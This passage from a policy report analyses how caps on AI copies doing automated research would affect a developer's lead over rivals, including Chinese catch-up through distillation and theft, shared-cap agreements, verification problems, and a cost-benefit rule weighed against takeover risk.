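A rival that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does. ChinaTalk compares following a leader to drafting in cycling, where a rider faces less wind by staying behind another. Trailing developers can train on a stronger model's output, a method known as distillation, and use efficiency gains that the leader has already shown to work. Ideas also spread through blog posts, conversations and spying.

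ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow American ones in this way. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. If Chinese developers covered four to eight months of progress in that year, they would be working at a third to two-thirds of today's pace (our arithmetic). A cap on American developers would not stop their progress, so China would need longer than that to catch up, unless its own research sped up.

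In the extreme case, a rival can only copy the leader's work and always takes six months to do so. The rival then stays six months behind whether or not the leader has a cap. A cap delays each of the leader's new models, but the leader still sells each one without competition for six months.

Leaks are less helpful to a leader whose rival can run its own automated research. The leader's discoveries make that rival faster, and the rival has more copies to build on them. But the rival's discoveries also leak to the leader. If half of the extra progress that the uncapped rival makes each month in the original example reached the capped developer, the gap would close by 1.5 months each month, and the four-month lead would last 2.7 months instead of 1.3.

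Theft could make racing less valuable. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from able to keep determined governments out of their systems, so China might obtain a very capable model right after an American company trains it. A developer slowed by a cap could end up with a larger usable lead, but only if it used the time to improve its security.

### A cap for a few months

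The lead a developer loses to a temporary cap depends on when the cap ends. If the developer with the four-month lead over an automated, uncapped rival lifts its cap after one month, it has lost three months of lead and is still one month ahead, which is only six calendar days at five times the human-only pace. If it waits three months, it has lost nine months of progress and is five months behind, or one calendar month. Lifting the cap stops the gap from growing but doesn't close it, because both companies then work at the same pace.

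A temporary cap can set a developer back much less if its rival has not yet automated. The developer can keep the cap for 2.67 months and lift it on the day the rival automates. By then the developer has worked at a slower and perhaps safer pace, and its lead has still grown to 5.33 months. From then on, neither gains on the other. Without the cap, the developer's lead could have been eight months longer.

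To do this, the developer would have to know when its rival had automated. It would lose three months of lead for every month it took to notice. A company can watch its rivals' published models and hiring, but it can see little of their internal research. Outside auditors who see inside every company would therefore reduce the lead a developer loses under a temporary cap, as well as make the cap easier to enforce.

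Ending a cap carries its own risk, because developers keep buying chips while it is in force and can then put all of them into research at once. The AI Futures Project describes this unused capacity as "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast progress if an agreement collapsed. A commentator in *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may not be the main source of danger, since researchers would also have had more time to learn how to make AI systems safe. A fast recovery would also reduce the economic loss by returning some of the delayed value, but it might undo part of the safety gain.

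### If the winner takes everything

So far, this report has assumed that each month of lost lead costs a developer about the same amount. In a winner-take-all market, however, a cap would cost the developer almost everything if it kept the developer from finishing first, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the first company to build a particular system, such as one that can do any office job, gets the entire market. The automated, uncapped rival overtakes the capped developer with the four-month lead after that developer has made 2.7 months of progress, so the developer wins only if the system is closer than that. Against the rival that has yet to automate, the limit is 8.9 months of progress. Without a cap, the developer would win however far away the system was. A company that expects the market to work this way, but doesn't know how far away the system is, has a strong reason to refuse even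 a moderate cap.

The AI market has not behaved like this so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown quickly over the past two years, and You and Bye report that Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Several companies have led Epoch AI's index without driving the others out. Customers can usually switch models easily, so a company that loses its lead can readily regain it.

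Lost sales could still compound even if no single developer wins the race. Cunningham and colleagues model a financial feedback in which higher output pays for more computing power and data, which then raise capability further. A capped developer that earns less can buy fewer chips the next year, which slows its research beyond the slowdown from running fewer copies. But as long as investors pay for most of the chips, this effect depends on their long-run expectations for the company, and they might accept a slower year if they thought the cap would end.

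### Can one developer afford to go first?

Many people at AI companies want slower progress, but few companies want to be the only one to slow down. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company that holds back lets its rivals release better models and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

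The calculation of the lead supports this view for a company whose closest rival has the same technology and many chips. Such a company, if it had a two-month lead, would lose first place within three weeks under the severe cap from the example. It could try a much milder cap, but that would probably also do less for safety.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that would delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It concedes that its plan would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but accepts these losses because it considers the race more dangerous.

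The argument that a leader can slow down and stay ahead mostly concerns the United States as a whole. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI researchers would shrink the country's lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. Another is that Chinese developers are short of chips. ChinaTalk also argues that the revenue American companies lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

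The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China seemed about to overtake it. It estimates that slowing development at home could provide at most about a year of extra time unless China also chose to regulate. That year is available only if the government restricts every American company. A company that slowed down alone would have to worry about rivals a few weeks behind it.

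A company with a cap might keep its best researchers, though Rodriguez fears it would lose them. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter this summer asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. Some of them might prefer to work for a company that had already slowed down. But they asked for a common policy, and signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than turning down a job at the leading company.

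### Caps that everyone shares

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario for an agreement that would slow every developer. In Plan A, the course it recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 describes the plan as an arms control deal that still lets research on controlling AI advance.

Plan A would slow algorithmic progress in particular, the kind that extra AI researchers would speed up. It would make all AI research public, so any company that found a better algorithm would have to share it with its competitors. The AI Futures Project expects this to discourage companies from looking for better algorithms. The plan also includes a mechanism for destroying computing power on both sides, to stop either country from suddenly using its stockpile of chips if the agreement failed.

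For the United States alone, the AI Futures Project suggests several rules that could serve the same purpose as a cap on copies:

- A pause would stop companies from improving frontier models, for example by making them use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
- Minimum shares would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research.
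- An age limit would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to work on AI research.
- A risk limit would require each company to stay below a level of danger that independent assessors estimate.

The minimum shares are much stricter than a cap on copies. They leave 5% of a company's computing power for training, experiments and AI researchers combined, while a cap on copies restricts only the AI researchers. The minimum shares also ensure that the company earns money from most of its chips.

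The age limit acts somewhat like a cap on copies. At 14 index points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 10.5 points behind. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies. By our arithmetic, the age limit therefore reduces effective labour as much as removing 79% to 96% of the copies would. The loss grows when progress accelerates, because a nine-month-old model is then more points behind. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, since the rule would hardly affect a company if AI research never sped up much.

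It is less favorable to rules that fix a constant share. Most of the extra time from such a rule comes while the systems are still fairly weak, but the time would be more valuable later, when progress is more dangerous and AI can help with safety research. A proportional cap on copies has a similar weakness. A government could address this by starting with a loose cap and tightening it as the copies improved, though the monthly loss would rise as well.

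Chan and colleagues do not propose a particular number or share. They want governments to prepare ways to verify that companies and countries are keeping an agreement to pace automated research. They also recommend deciding in advance how to respond if another country suddenly scales up its automated research. They warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Such a rule would cost the other companies as much as a cap that each had adopted alone.

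The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would wait for evidence of danger. Once automated research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. This plan would cost almost nothing if the danger never appeared. In a companion article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, and ask that any rule not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers.

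Every participant in these agreements has a reason to cheat. In the opening example, a company that is four months behind and secretly ignores a shared cap can take the lead in 1.3 months. Inspectors who visit twice a year would find out too late. A cap on copies is also harder to check than a limit on chips, because the same hardware can run AI researchers one hour and customers' requests the next. The AI Futures Project would place auditors inside the companies to examine what the models were doing, and thinks the auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice. Under an agreement between countries, inspectors would also have to find any chips a government had hidden.

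### When a cap is worth its cost

A cap is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the value it can be expected to lose:

(risk without the cap − risk with the cap) × size of the harm > expected value lost

The value lost includes delayed products and any lasting loss of position, minus whatever the developer earns from the freed chips. For a company, it also includes sales that go to competitors, but a government should leave most of those sales out of its estimate.

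The calculation changes a little if the harm would destroy everything the technology might otherwise have been worth. The largest share of that value worth giving up is then:

(risk without the cap − risk with the cap) ÷ (1 − risk with the cap)

To illustrate its risk-based rule, the AI Futures Project supposes that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% with careful regulation. With these numbers, the rule would be worth having even if it reduced the value of a good outcome by 58%, which is far more than any of the revenue losses above could plausibly be. If the risk is 1% and a cap cuts it to 0.5%, the cap is worth only about 0.5% of that value. A precise estimate of the economic loss may therefore settle the question for someone who believes these lower numbers, but it is hardly needed by someone who believes the AI Futures Project's.

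Companies will usually accept less restraint than a government would want, because they bear only part of the harm. Suppose a cap costs a developer $15 billion and the accident it is meant to prevent would cost the world $1 trillion. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the cap would be worthwhile once it lowered the chance of the accident by 1.5 percentage points. If the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, the cap would have to lower the chance by 15 points. Stronger liability would narrow this gap without requiring the government to decide how many copies are safe.

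A unilateral cap can also increase the risk of disaster by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster without a cap and a 5% chance with one, while its rival would have a 20% chance if it took the lead. If the careful developer would certainly stay ahead without the cap, the cap reduces the overall risk only if the rival's chance of taking the lead stays below one in three; at exactly one in three, the developer loses money and the risk is unchanged.
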